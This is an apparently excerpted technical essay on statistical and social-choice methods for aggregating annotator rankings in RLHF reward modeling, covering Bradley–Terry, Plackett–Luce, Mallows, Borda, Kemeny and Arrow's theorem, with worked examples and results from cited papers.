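Kemeny's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first. If that winner were ranked lower, moving it up one place would change the order of only one pair, to match the majority, and so reduce the total disagreement with the submitted rankings. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard in general, although a slate of four responses has only 24 possible orders and a slate of nine has 362,880. The rule also produces an order without reward gaps, so developers need another way to decide how strongly to favor one response over the next.

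### Why the models pick different winners

In the Bradley–Terry model, an upset becomes less likely as the gap between two rewards grows, so contests with C provide evidence about A and B. B beats C 5–0, while A beats C only 3–2, which suggests that B is well above A. This indirect evidence outweighs A's 3–2 win over B. In the Mallows model, each pair that a ranking orders differently from the central ranking multiplies its probability by the same factor φ. As central rankings, A, B, C and B, A, C differ only in how they order A and B, so A, B, C fits the votes better because A beats B.

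The Plackett–Luce result also depends on whether annotators build their rankings from the top down or from the bottom up. Suppose they pick the worst response first, then the worst of the rest. The fitted weights then measure how likely a response is to be picked as worst, and they are 0.14 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.68 for C. A has the lowest weight and is therefore the best response, whereas the same formula applied from the top down gives a different winner.

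The cause is the asymmetry of Gumbel noise, whose long upper tail makes a weak response come first by luck more often than a strong one comes last. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the weakest of three responses comes first 14 percent of the time, while the strongest comes last 10 percent of the time. In the usual top-down model, last places are therefore strong evidence against a response, and A has two of them. Reversing the direction makes first places stronger evidence in a response's favor, and A has three. Bradley–Terry avoids this problem because the difference between two Gumbel draws is symmetric.

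Five rankings are too few to show which model is right, because they are only about 17 percent more probable under the best Mallows fit than under the best top-down Plackett–Luce fit. The two models give different winners, so a developer who chooses one for convenience also determines the winner.

### Splitting rankings into pairs

The Bradley–Terry fit treated five rankings as 15 separate comparisons. This is called rank-breaking, and the comparisons it produces are not independent. An annotator who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so the third pair adds no information.

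InstructGPT is the best-known example of the practice. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the losses of all the pairs from each ranking. Lambert explains that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate training because they produce more pairs. Keeping the pairs together also saved computation, since the reward model scored each response once rather than once for every pair it appeared in.

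*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares this approach with fitting Plackett–Luce to whole rankings. It assumes that Plackett–Luce is the true model and that rewards are linear in known features. Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true rewards, but the whole-ranking method has a smaller variance when there is plenty of data.

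Their formulas imply that, when all the responses in a slate are equally good, splitting rankings into pairs causes a modest loss, requiring about 6 percent more rankings for the same precision with slates of four and about 14 percent more with slates of nine. Treating each pair as an independent comparison is a more serious mistake. In the same setting, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry about as much information as 11 independent comparisons, and the six pairs from a ranking of four carry about as much as 3.6. Averaging the losses within each prompt overcorrects, because it gives a ranking of four as much influence as a ranking of nine.

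A model trained on reward estimates that are accurate on average can still perform poorly. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward gives, on average, a reward at least 0.1 below that of the best response, however many comparisons are collected. This happens because the comparisons cover some responses so poorly that their estimates can be too high by chance. Lowering the estimated reward of poorly covered responses solves the problem.

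#### When the estimate still converges

Splitting complete rankings into pairs works because, under Plackett–Luce, the probability that one response ranks above another anywhere in a longer ranking is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula (*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, 2018). Slates of different lengths cause no difficulty in principle. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, proved that estimates from full rankings, from their top places and from split pairs all converge as the number of compared items grows, provided the comparisons connect the items well enough.

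Using only some of the pairs in a ranking can introduce an error that more data will not remove. Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out which selections of pairs avoid this error under Plackett–Luce, and Khetan and Oh explain the result. If an estimator compares the response at a given rank with even one lower-ranked response, it must compare that response with all lower-ranked responses and weight those comparisons equally.

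| What the data contain | Pairs to use | Converges to the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | All pairs | Yes |
| Best response only | Best against each of the others | Yes |
| Top few places, in order | Each of these against everything below it | Yes |
| Complete ranking | Only neighboring places | No |
| Complete ranking | Only best against worst | No |
| A good group and a bad group, both unordered | Each good response against each bad one | No |

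*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) notes that many academic studies score several responses but train only on the highest and lowest. If the true weights of three responses are 4, 2 and 1, the weights estimated from only these best-against-worst pairs converge to 8, 2.4 and 1. The order is right, but the gaps are too wide, which has a similar effect to training with a higher β.

The rule for safe selections also depends on Gumbel noise. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) cites a result from Azari Soufiani and colleagues that no consistent rank-breaking exists for random utility models in general.

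For partial rankings, an alternative is to add up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every complete ranking that fits the data. Khetan and Oh warn that the number of terms can grow factorially, but this is less of a problem with short slates. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact sum by working through subsets of the responses. A group of eight responses has only 256 subsets, and in their coding experiments the calculation added less than 0.1 percent to training time.

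The partial rankings come from automatic checks. One program ranks above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. On a small programming exercise with 60 checks, all 15 training runs that used these rankings reached a 90 percent chance of writing a fully correct program, after about 100,000 sampled programs on average. When the reward was the share of checks passed, only 7 of 15 runs reached that level within 512,000 sampled programs.

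### Training on whole rankings

Recent methods often skip the separate reward model. The formula for the trained model in RLHF can be turned around to give each response's reward:

r(y) = (1/β) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce depend only on differences in reward, so the constant cancels. Substituting the expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives direct preference optimization (DPO), and using the Plackett–Luce likelihood instead gives a version for rankings.

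#### Rank-choice models

Tang and Feng extend the idea to other models of ranking, including a Mallows model. The usual Mallows distance makes the probability of a choice hard to calculate, so they use a different distance that gives a simple formula. The probability of choosing a response from a slate is proportional to φ^h, where h is the number of responses in the slate that rank above it in the central ranking. Between two responses, the better one is chosen with probability 1/(1 + φ), regardless of the gap in quality.

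The Mallows model gives a loss that counts pairs in the wrong order. Gradient descent cannot optimize this count because it changes in jumps, so Tang and Feng replace each jump with a smooth logistic curve. The smoothed loss has its largest gradients on pairs whose rewards are close together, whereas DPO has its largest gradients on pairs that the model orders most confidently against the label. Wrong labels therefore do less damage under the Mallows loss.

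They generated several responses to each prompt, ranked them with an existing reward model and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these rankings. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also has a version that corrects for answer length. Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical problems.

| Training loss | Feedback | AlpacaEval 2 | Corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
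|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO | All pairs from the top two of five | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Plackett–Luce | Top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows | One pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows | Top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Splitting the rankings did worst on every measure. The top-two pairs are a safe selection by the rule above, so failure to converge cannot explain the result. Overfitting to correlated pairs is more likely, since it also happened with InstructGPT.

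The evidence for longer rankings is weaker than it first appears in the table. With one pair per prompt, the Mallows loss already beat DPO by 8.5 points on ordinary AlpacaEval, about two-thirds of its total gain, so most of the improvement came from the loss rather than from longer rankings. When scores were corrected for response length, its lead with top-two feedback was less than one point. On the corrected measure, DPO led by 58.0 to 55.6 percent on Gemma-2-9B, while the Mallows version led by 29.6 to 23.3 percent on Mistral-7B.

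Ranking more places did not clearly help either. With five responses, the ordinary AlpacaEval score was 51.2 percent with only the best response, 53.0 percent with the top two, and 51.1 percent with the complete order, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) used Plackett–Luce to merge language models' rankings of how strongly texts express a value, and found that ranking texts in pairs gave the best balance of reliability and cost.

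#### Ranked f-divergence objectives

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* defines two distributions over responses, one that favors high-ranked responses and one that favors low-ranked ones. It does not model how rankings arise. Training maximizes the distance between the two distributions, as measured by an f-divergence. The f-divergences are a family of such measures, and each gives a different loss.

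With total variation as the measure, the loss is equivalent to a positional scoring rule that assigns fixed points to each place, multiplies them by σ(r) and adds them up. For five responses, the points are 0.40, 0.26, 0.07, −0.19 and −0.54, so the largest step is between fourth and last place. For three responses, they are 0.67, 0.11 and −0.78. On the (1, s, 0) scale, this is an s of about 0.62, between Borda and veto, and B would again get the most points in the joke example.

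In the experiments, a reward model ranked five responses per prompt. The next table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before training.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows (Tang and Feng) | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
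| Total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

A separate test compared training on pairs with training on whole rankings for the same number of steps. It measured the rank correlation between the trained model's order and the target order, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, DPO on pairs reached 0.100, its Plackett–Luce version reached 0.113, and the reverse Kullback–Leibler loss reached 0.165. Here too, changing the loss raised the correlation more than replacing pairs with whole rankings did.

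A single reward model produced all the rankings in both sets of experiments, and the f-divergence study kept only rankings with clear gaps between neighboring scores. The results are therefore evidence about how well the losses learn one consistent order, not how well they merge the rankings of people who disagree.

### Mixtures for annotators who differ

All the models so far assume that every annotator, including the two who put A last, observes the same underlying order with some noise. A mixture model instead allows several groups of annotators, each with its own rewards. If group c makes up a share α_c of the annotators, the probability of a ranking is the sum over groups of α_c times the ranking's Plackett–Luce probability under that group's rewards.

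The usual way to fit a mixture is to alternate between two steps. The first is to calculate the probability that each ranking came from each group. The second is to update the group shares and refit each group's rewards, weighting each ranking by the probability that it came from that group.

Short rankings may not contain enough information to identify groups of annotators with different preferences. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. In one population, half the annotators rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. If each annotator sees only three of the responses, the two populations produce the same data.

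*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) gives the general limit. With k groups and rankings of m responses, different mixtures can produce identical data whenever m ≤ 2k − 1. Two groups therefore need slates of at least four responses, and three groups need at least six. Pairs and the three jokes are too short for any mixture. The limit applies to rankings considered one at a time, and knowing which rankings came from the same person provides extra information.

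Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings by having the starting model write more responses and placing these, unordered, below the ones that annotators ranked. They prove that enough additional responses make the groups identifiable, but the proof requires rankings in which any response could have come first, whereas they assume that the new responses always come last. In a check of this assumption with trained ranking models, more than 81 percent of the new responses scored below the existing ones.

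They tested the method on two datasets with known groups. In UltraFeedback, the groups are four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, and each ranking covers four responses. In Persona, the groups are 12 demographic profiles, and each ranking covers two responses.

| Method | UltraFeedback: correct group | UltraFeedback: correct order of pairs | Persona: correct group | Persona: correct order of pairs |
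|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single ranking model | – | 63.3% | – | 57.7% |
| Best Bradley–Terry mixture | 27.2% | 60.6% | 19.6% | 53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

The Bradley–Terry mixtures barely beat chance at finding the four UltraFeedback groups. MoPLEx's accuracy on pairs fell from 75.0 to 70.7 percent without the additional responses, and to 65.5 percent with a single group. The version without additional responses had four groups and only four responses per ranking, well below the theoretical limit, yet it still beat every single-group model. A neural network can use the text of thousands of responses to tell groups apart, which the theory does not account for. The test was also fairly easy, because Li and colleagues selected UltraFeedback prompts on which the four criteria gave different rankings.

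A mixture model describes disagreement without resolving it. For the jokes, a perfect division would separate the three annotators who rank A first from the two who rank B first, and a developer who wants a single reward would still have to combine the groups. The developer could average the groups' rewards in proportion to group size, but each group is unanimous, so its fitted rewards have no finite maximum. The average would then depend on how the developer kept them finite.

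## When a likelihood fit and a point count give the same order

Borda's rule and the Bradley–Terry fit both put the jokes in the order B, A, C. The two methods always produce the same order when each response has its own free score and annotators compare every pair equally often. This holds even when the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators badly, as it does here.

### The proof

Let p_ij be the share of annotators who prefer response i to response j. With equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the log-likelihood is proportional to

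sum over pairs of p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + p_ji log σ(r_j − r_i).

1. Take the derivative with respect to one reward, r_i. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), and p_ij + p_ji = 1, so each pair that includes i contributes p_ij − σ(r_i − r_j).
2. Set the sum of these contributions to zero. At the maximum, the sum of p_ij over all rivals j equals the sum of σ(r_i − r_j). The left side is the response's observed total of vote shares, which is its Borda score up to a constant factor. The right side is the total that the fitted model predicts.
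3. Add 1/2 to both sides. Since σ(r_i − r_i) = 1/2, the right side becomes f(r_i), where f(t) = σ(t − r₁) + … + σ(t − r_m). The function f is the same for every response, and it always rises with t. A higher Borda score therefore goes with a higher reward, and equal scores go with equal rewards.

The jokes show the second step in numbers.

| Response | Observed vote shares | Total | Fitted probabilities | Total |
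|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 against B, 0.60 against C | 1.2 | 0.42, 0.78 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.40 against A, 1.00 against C | 1.4 | 0.58, 0.82 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.40 against A, 0 against B | 0.4 | 0.22, 0.18 | 0.4 |

The errors in the fitted probabilities cancel within each row.

The proof covers only the order of the responses, not the sizes of the gaps between their rewards. When responses are closely matched, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line with slope 1/4, and each reward is roughly 4/m times the gap between the response's total and the average total. For the jokes, this approximation puts B 0.27 above A and C 1.07 below A. The actual gaps are 0.31 and 1.24, because the curve flattens toward its ends, where the same gain in vote share requires a larger increase in reward. Replacing Borda points with Bradley–Terry rewards can therefore change the strength of the training signal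 even though the order stays the same.

Halpern and colleagues point out that training raises the probability of the response with the highest Borda score by the largest factor. That response may still not become the most likely one if it was rare before training. Without the divergence penalty, training would put all the probability on the Borda winner. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that even a tiny lead in votes would then be enough to give one response all the probability.

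### From chess tournaments to reward models

The agreement between likelihood fits and point counts has been known for nearly as long as the model has existed. Zermelo's paper on chess ratings, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English translation, 2001), begins with ordinary tournaments, in which every player meets every other equally often and the number of wins determines the ranking. Zermelo wrote that counting wins works well there but "fails completely for broken-off tournaments", the kind he designed his model for, in which some players have played more games than others.

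According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo also proved that in a complete tournament the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their totals. Lester Ford derived this again in 1957, apparently without knowing Zermelo's work. In 1963 Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed that, among models in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings, only Zermelo's has this property. In Thurstone's model, for instance, the equation at the maximum multiplies each pair's prediction error by a weight, which is 1.6 for evenly matched responses and 2.4 for responses two standard deviations apart, so not all wins count the same. Thurstone's fit agreed with Borda on the jokes, but that agreement isn't guaranteed in general.

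The agreement between the two methods leaves open whether their shared order is sensible when the model is false. Huber (1963) partly answered this in *Pairwise Comparison and Ranking* by showing that ranking by total wins has minimax properties in certain classes of models, meaning that it gives the best protection against the worst case in the class.

Halpern and colleagues note that early statements of the theorem assumed that the vote shares came from a Bradley–Terry model. The algebra above does not use that assumption. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) stated the result in close to its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

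Their version covers more than disagreement between people. They define hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was, the day of the week, or the instructions the annotator followed. In one part of one of Anthropic's public datasets, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in another part they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts combines the two criteria by Borda's rule, as if each criterion were a block of voters.

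*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same profile as the jokes, with colors in place of responses, to object to standard RLHF. Three of five people rank blue first, yet the reward model gives red the highest score. Halpern and colleagues describe the same behavior more neutrally, saying that Borda's rule favors responses that do reasonably well against many others and penalizes those that divide people. Critics reply that this favors bland responses over distinctive ones, which is a fair worry about a language model that many millions of people use.

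### When the equivalence holds

The proof relies on changing one response's reward while holding the others fixed. A neural reward model cannot do this exactly, because the rewards it assigns depend on shared parameters. If the model is restricted enough, it can contradict a unanimous preference. The proof also uses the annotators' vote shares. If a developer first replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, the same fit ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each response wins.

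The likelihood must also have a finite maximum, and it has none if only the three annotators who rank A first take part. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting a multiple of the sum of squared rewards. This adds a term proportional to r_i to the right side of the equation in step 2, which still rises with r_i, so the penalized fit keeps Borda's order however strong the penalty is. The order survives even without a penalty, as long as the comparisons are even. If one group of responses beats another every time, the gap between them grows without limit, so the fit gives no finite size for it, but the order still matches Borda's because every member of the winning group has a higher Borda score than every member of the losing group.

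The most important condition in practice is how often annotators see each pair. Showing every pair equally often is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Suppose each comparison draws two responses independently from a pool in which response j has share d_j. The pair i, j then enters the likelihood with weight d_i × d_j. The factor d_i cancels from the equation for response i, and the rest of the proof holds with each vote share weighted by the rival's share of the pool. The fit therefore ranks responses by their average vote share against that pool.

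The composition of the pool can decide the winner. For the jokes, the difference between the weighted scores of A and B is

score(A) − score(B) = 0.1 − 0.5 × d_C.

A comes first if polite refusals make up less than a fifth of the pool, and B comes first if they make up more. The winner would therefore depend on how often the language model refuses, even with the same five annotators holding the same opinions.

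If the annotators' choices followed a Bradley–Terry model, the order would not depend on which comparisons were sampled. Each response's score would be a weighted average of σ(r_i − r_j), which rises with r_i whatever the weights. A developer can therefore check the model by fitting it to differently sampled comparisons. If the fits keep producing different orders, and chance does not explain it, a single scale does not describe the annotators.

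### Uneven comparisons

The proof fails if responses face different sets of rivals, because f then differs between responses. This can happen when a developer collects feedback in rounds and later rounds compare the best responses with each other. A response that reaches the later rounds meets stronger rivals and wins less often.

In a hypothetical example, responses D, E, F and G have true Bradley–Terry weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1, so each beats the next 75 percent of the time. Annotators compare D with E 100 times, E with F 20 times, and F with G 100 times, and the results match these probabilities exactly.

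| Response | True weight | Comparisons | Wins | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 27 | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| E | 9 | 120 | 40 | 33% |
| F | 3 | 120 | 80 | 67% |
| G | 1 | 100 | 25 | 25% |

F's share of wins is twice E's, although E beat F 15 to 5. E's low share comes from its 100 meetings with D. The Bradley–Terry fit recovers the four true weights and puts E above F, which is the kind of result Zermelo built the model to produce. *Paired comparisons analysis*, an axiomatic study of ranking methods for tournaments in general, found that the Bradley–Terry fit was among the best methods on the properties it considered.

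The correction depends on the responses sharing a common scale of strength. D was never compared with F or G, and the model fills those gaps by assuming that a response's strength against one rival carries over to the others. When annotators have conflicting tastes, that assumption has no basis. In the joke example, if annotators compare A with B and A with C equally often, but B with C less than a third as often, the fit puts A first instead of B. There is no true order to recover in this case, and A moves ahead only because the sampling reduced the influence of B's 5–0 win over C.

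If every pair has some data, a developer can restore Borda's order by weighting the comparisons so that each pair has the same total influence. However, the few votes on a rarely compared pair then count heavily, which amplifies any noise in them. If some pairs have no data, as with D and F, weighting cannot help, and the ranking must depend on an assumption about the missing votes.

### Plackett–Luce begins as a scoring rule

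Fitting Plackett–Luce to whole rankings has no matching theorem, though its first step is a point count. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, and the derivative of its log-likelihood for one response is the number of choices the response won minus the number the model predicted it would win. A response in place k takes part in k choices and wins only the last of them. If all rewards start out equal, its chances of winning were 1/m, then 1/(m − 1), and so on. Its derivative is

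1 − [1/m + 1/(m − 1) + … + 1/(m − k + 1)].

In the first gradient step, each ranking gives a response points that depend only on its place. For three responses, the points are 2/3, 1/6 and −5/6. Rescaled so that first place gets 1 and last place gets 0, they become (1, 2/3, 0), compared with Borda's (1, 1/2, 0). The jokes then score 3 for A, 4 for B and 1.33 for C. B leads A by one point, twice its lead under Borda on the same scale.

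In a slate of three, last place subtracts 5/6 of a point, while first place adds only 2/3. The first-place response won a choice in which it had one chance in three. The last-place response lost that choice and then lost another at even odds, which is stronger evidence of weakness. The imbalance is greater in longer slates because the step from place k to the next is worth 1/(m − k) in a slate of m responses. In a slate of nine, the step into last place is 37 percent of the whole range of points, and the step down from first place is only 5 percent. Under Borda, each step is 12.5 percent.

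Bradley–Terry also starts with a point count, the Borda score. If gradient ascent starts from equal rewards and takes small steps, the rewards stay in Borda order throughout the fit, so stopping early changes the gaps between them but not their order. If two rewards became equal, the derivative would still be greater for the response with the higher Borda score, and its reward would move ahead again.

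A finished Plackett–Luce fit can order responses differently from its initial point count. The clearest case is the bottom-up version, in which annotators pick the worst response first. Its starting points are (1, 1/3, 0), exactly the spacing at which A and B tie, so the first step moves A and B by the same amount, but the finished fit puts A ahead of B. Two annotators picked A as the worst response and then picked C over B as the next worst. At the start, the model gives B an even chance of being picked second, so B's score rises because it wasn't. After the first step, the model rates C as much more likely to be picked, so the same choice raises B's score less.

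In general, the points for a place depend on the rewards of the rivals that remained at each choice, so they change as the rewards change. Two responses with the same number of firsts, seconds and thirds can end up with different rewards. A developer who stops a Plackett–Luce fit early may therefore get a different order of responses, not just smaller gaps between their rewards.

### Which voting rules are statistical estimates

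One can also start with a voting rule and look for a statistical model that justifies it, as Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm did in 2005. They supposed that a correct ranking exists and that each annotator independently reports a noisy version of it. A noise model gives the probability of each possible report under each possible correct ranking. A voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator if, for some noise model, it always outputs the ranking that, if correct, would make the reports most probable.

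*Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, 2009) proves that a rule that treats all responses alike is a maximum likelihood estimator if and only if each annotator's report gives points to every possible output ranking and the ranking with the most points wins. One half of the proof takes logarithms, which turn a product of probabilities into a sum of points. The other half turns points back into probabilities. If a report v gives s(v, r) points to an output ranking r, the proof makes the probability of v given r proportional to 2 to the power s(v, r).

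Every positional scoring rule passes this test. An output ranking of m responses gets m − 1 times the positional points of its first response, plus m − 2 times those of its second, and so on. This total is highest when the output lists the responses from most points to fewest. Kemeny's rule also passes, since an output gets one point each time a report orders a pair of responses the same way. For three responses whose correct order is A, B, C, the recipe gives these noise models.

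| Reported ranking | Plurality | Borda | Veto | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 29% | 43% | 29% | 38% |
| A, C, B | 29% | 22% | 14% | 19% |
| B, A, C | 14% | 22% | 29% | 19% |
| B, C, A | 14% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 7% | 5% | 14% | 10% |
| C, B, A | 7% | 3% | 7% | 5% |

Plurality suits annotators who choose first place carefully and fill in the rest at random, while veto suits those who reliably spot only the worst response. The Kemeny column is a Mallows model with φ = 1/2, and the Borda column differs mainly by making large errors rarer. That small difference changes the result for the jokes. Under Borda's noise model, the five rankings are twice as probable if the correct order is B, A, C as if it is A, B, C, and under Kemeny's that ratio is reversed.

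A rule falls outside this class if it fails a version of reinforcement for whole rankings, which Conitzer and colleagues call consistency. If two groups of annotators have some output rankings in common, the merged group must produce exactly those rankings. Every maximum-likelihood estimator satisfies this, because the likelihood of the merged data is the product of the two groups' likelihoods, and a ranking that maximizes both factors maximizes the product. The Copeland, Bucklin, maximin and ranked pairs rules all fail, so none of them is a maximum-likelihood estimator under any noise model of this kind.

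Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places, is a maximum-likelihood estimator if and only if the number of annotators has an upper limit. The noise model needs some probabilities to be vastly smaller than others, and without a limit, enough additional votes will outweigh any fixed ratio between them.

Kemeny's rule satisfies consistency and always elects the Condorcet winner. This is compatible with the earlier proof that reinforcement and Condorcet's criterion conflict, because that proof concerned winners, while consistency concerns whole rankings. In the proof's example, Kemeny's rule gives the six newcomers a three-way tie between A > C > B, C > B > A, and B > A > C, and gives the original five annotators A > B > C. The two groups have no output ranking in common, so consistency does not restrict the merged result.

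Every scoring vector has a statistical justification, which weakens one argument for preferring probabilistic models to point counts. The strength of that justification depends on how closely the vector's noise model resembles the mistakes annotators make. Conitzer and colleagues also limit the approach to questions with a correct answer, such as which web page is more relevant.

### Very noisy rankings lead back to Borda

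Under a Mallows model, Kemeny's rule finds the most probable correct ranking at any level of noise. A developer may only want the response most likely to be best, which may not be the one at the top of that ranking. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah proved in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) that when the noise is high enough, the response most likely to be best is a Borda winner. H. Peyton Young had found this earlier for a similar model, and the 2012 paper extended the result to other kinds of data and to choosing several responses at once.

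The proof adds up the probabilities of all the rankings that put a given response first. A ranking's probability is proportional to φ^D, where D is the number of pairwise disagreements between that ranking and the annotators. When φ = 1 − ε and ε is very small, φ^D is approximately 1 − εD, so the response most likely to be best is the one whose first-place rankings have the fewest disagreements on average. Pairs without the response don't affect this comparison, because half of these rankings order each such pair one way and half the other. The comparison therefore depends only on the votes against the response, and the Borda winner has the fewest.

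For the jokes, the two rankings that put A first have 4 and 9 disagreements, and the two that put B first have 5 and 6. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, the probability of being best is proportional to φ⁴ + φ⁹ for A and φ⁵ + φ⁶ for B.

| φ | Chance that A is best | Chance that B is best | Chance that C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (the fitted value) | 62% | 38% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 37% | 40% | 23% |

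A and B are equally likely to be best when φ is about 0.68. Above that, B is the better choice, even though A, B, C remains the most probable single ranking. This is because A's chance of being best comes mostly from one ranking that fits well, while B's comes from two that fit fairly well.

The threshold depends on the amount of data. With fifty annotators in the same proportions, all the exponents are ten times as large, and B overtakes A only when φ exceeds about 0.96, the level at which annotators in the noise model order a pair correctly about 51 percent of the time. The result therefore supports Borda's rule when judgments are noisy and there are few of them, such as one ranking or a handful per slate. Procaccia and colleagues found in experiments that their high-noise methods also did well at more ordinary noise levels. Where they could compute the true optimum, it and the high-noise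 methods performed almost identically.

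## Irrelevant alternatives and near-duplicate responses

Without response C, the polite refusal, the annotators would have compared only the two jokes. Three prefer the biting joke, A, and two prefer the mild one, B, so A would win under every method described so far. With C included, Borda's rule, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce all rank B first, although no annotator's preference between the jokes has changed.

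| Slate | Share of wins, A and B | Bradley–Terry reward, A minus B | Plackett–Luce reward, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% and 40% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A, B and C | 60% and 70% | −0.31 | −0.49 |

C is nobody's first choice and loses to both jokes, so many researchers treat the reversal as a defect. Others reply that C's position in each ranking is evidence of how strongly annotators feel about A and B.

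### Two conditions with one name

Two different conditions go by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and research on RLHF uses it for both.

Arrow's independence, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, requires a method of merging rankings to order A and B the same way in two profiles if each annotator orders them the same way in both. Borda's rule fails this requirement. When three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two annotators change their rankings to B, A, C, everyone's order of A and B stays the same, but A now beats B by 8 points to 7.

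In the new profile, everyone ranks C last. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) treats such a candidate as not running, because it has no effect on the order of the others. Removing C from the slate is therefore a special case of Arrow's test.

Luce's independence, by contrast, is an empirical assumption about how people choose, not a standard of fairness. It holds only if annotators' odds of picking one response over another stay the same when the other responses in the slate change.

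Plackett–Luce assumes Luce's condition, but the order it produces can violate Arrow's. Its fitted weights for the jokes, 0.32 for A and 0.53 for B, imply odds of about 3 to 5 between them whether or not C is available. However, those weights were fitted to rankings that include C, and refitting without C gives odds of 3 to 2, which puts A ahead of B.

If all the annotators followed one Plackett–Luce model, enough data would remove this discrepancy, since fits with and without C would recover the same odds. The joke annotators don't follow such a model. With all three responses available, three annotators choose A, two choose B and none choose C. Without B, its two supporters switch to C, so the odds of choosing C over A rise from 0 to 2/3. Disagreement alone can cause this, because the choices of a randomly selected annotator may violate Luce's condition even when each annotator's own choices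 satisfy it.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow proved that with three or more responses, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible profile.
- It respects unanimity.
- It has no dictator, meaning an annotator whose preferences always prevail.
- It satisfies Arrow's independence.

Maskin notes that virtually every rule in use meets the first three conditions, so in practice the theorem implies that ordinary ranking methods violate independence.

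The reason is easiest to see for methods that treat all annotators alike and all responses alike. Independence requires such a method to decide each pair from the votes on that pair alone. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for two options, only majority rule treats voters alike, treats options alike and lets any change of vote break a tie. A method that meets May's conditions on every pair must therefore always follow the majority, but majorities can form a cycle, which is not a ranking. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it replaces May's conditions with much weaker ones.

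Kemeny's rule keeps A first in the joke example, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives in other cases. Suppose three annotators rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A and two rank C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. Kemeny's rule returns A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrowest majority, C over A. If every annotator then moves B to the bottom, the rule returns C, A, B. A and C have switched places although no annotator changed the order in which they ranked those two.

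The theorem also covers reward models trained on rankings, because their scores rank the responses. It does not cover methods that collect more than rankings, or that return something other than a ranking, such as a maximal lottery. It also does not measure how often a method breaks independence. Kemeny's rule breaks it only when majorities form a cycle in at least one of the two profiles, whereas Borda's rule can break it without a cycle, as in the joke example, where A beats both rivals.

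### How a weaker copy helps

C sits directly below B in all five rankings. In voting theory, two candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them, so B and C are clones even though everyone prefers B to C. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) restates a test that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987: removing one of a group of clones should not change whether an outsider wins, or whether the winner comes from the group.

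Borda's rule fails the test. A beats B by 3 to 2 without C, and beats C by 3 to 2 without B. When both clones are present, B comes first because C loses to B five times and to A only three times.

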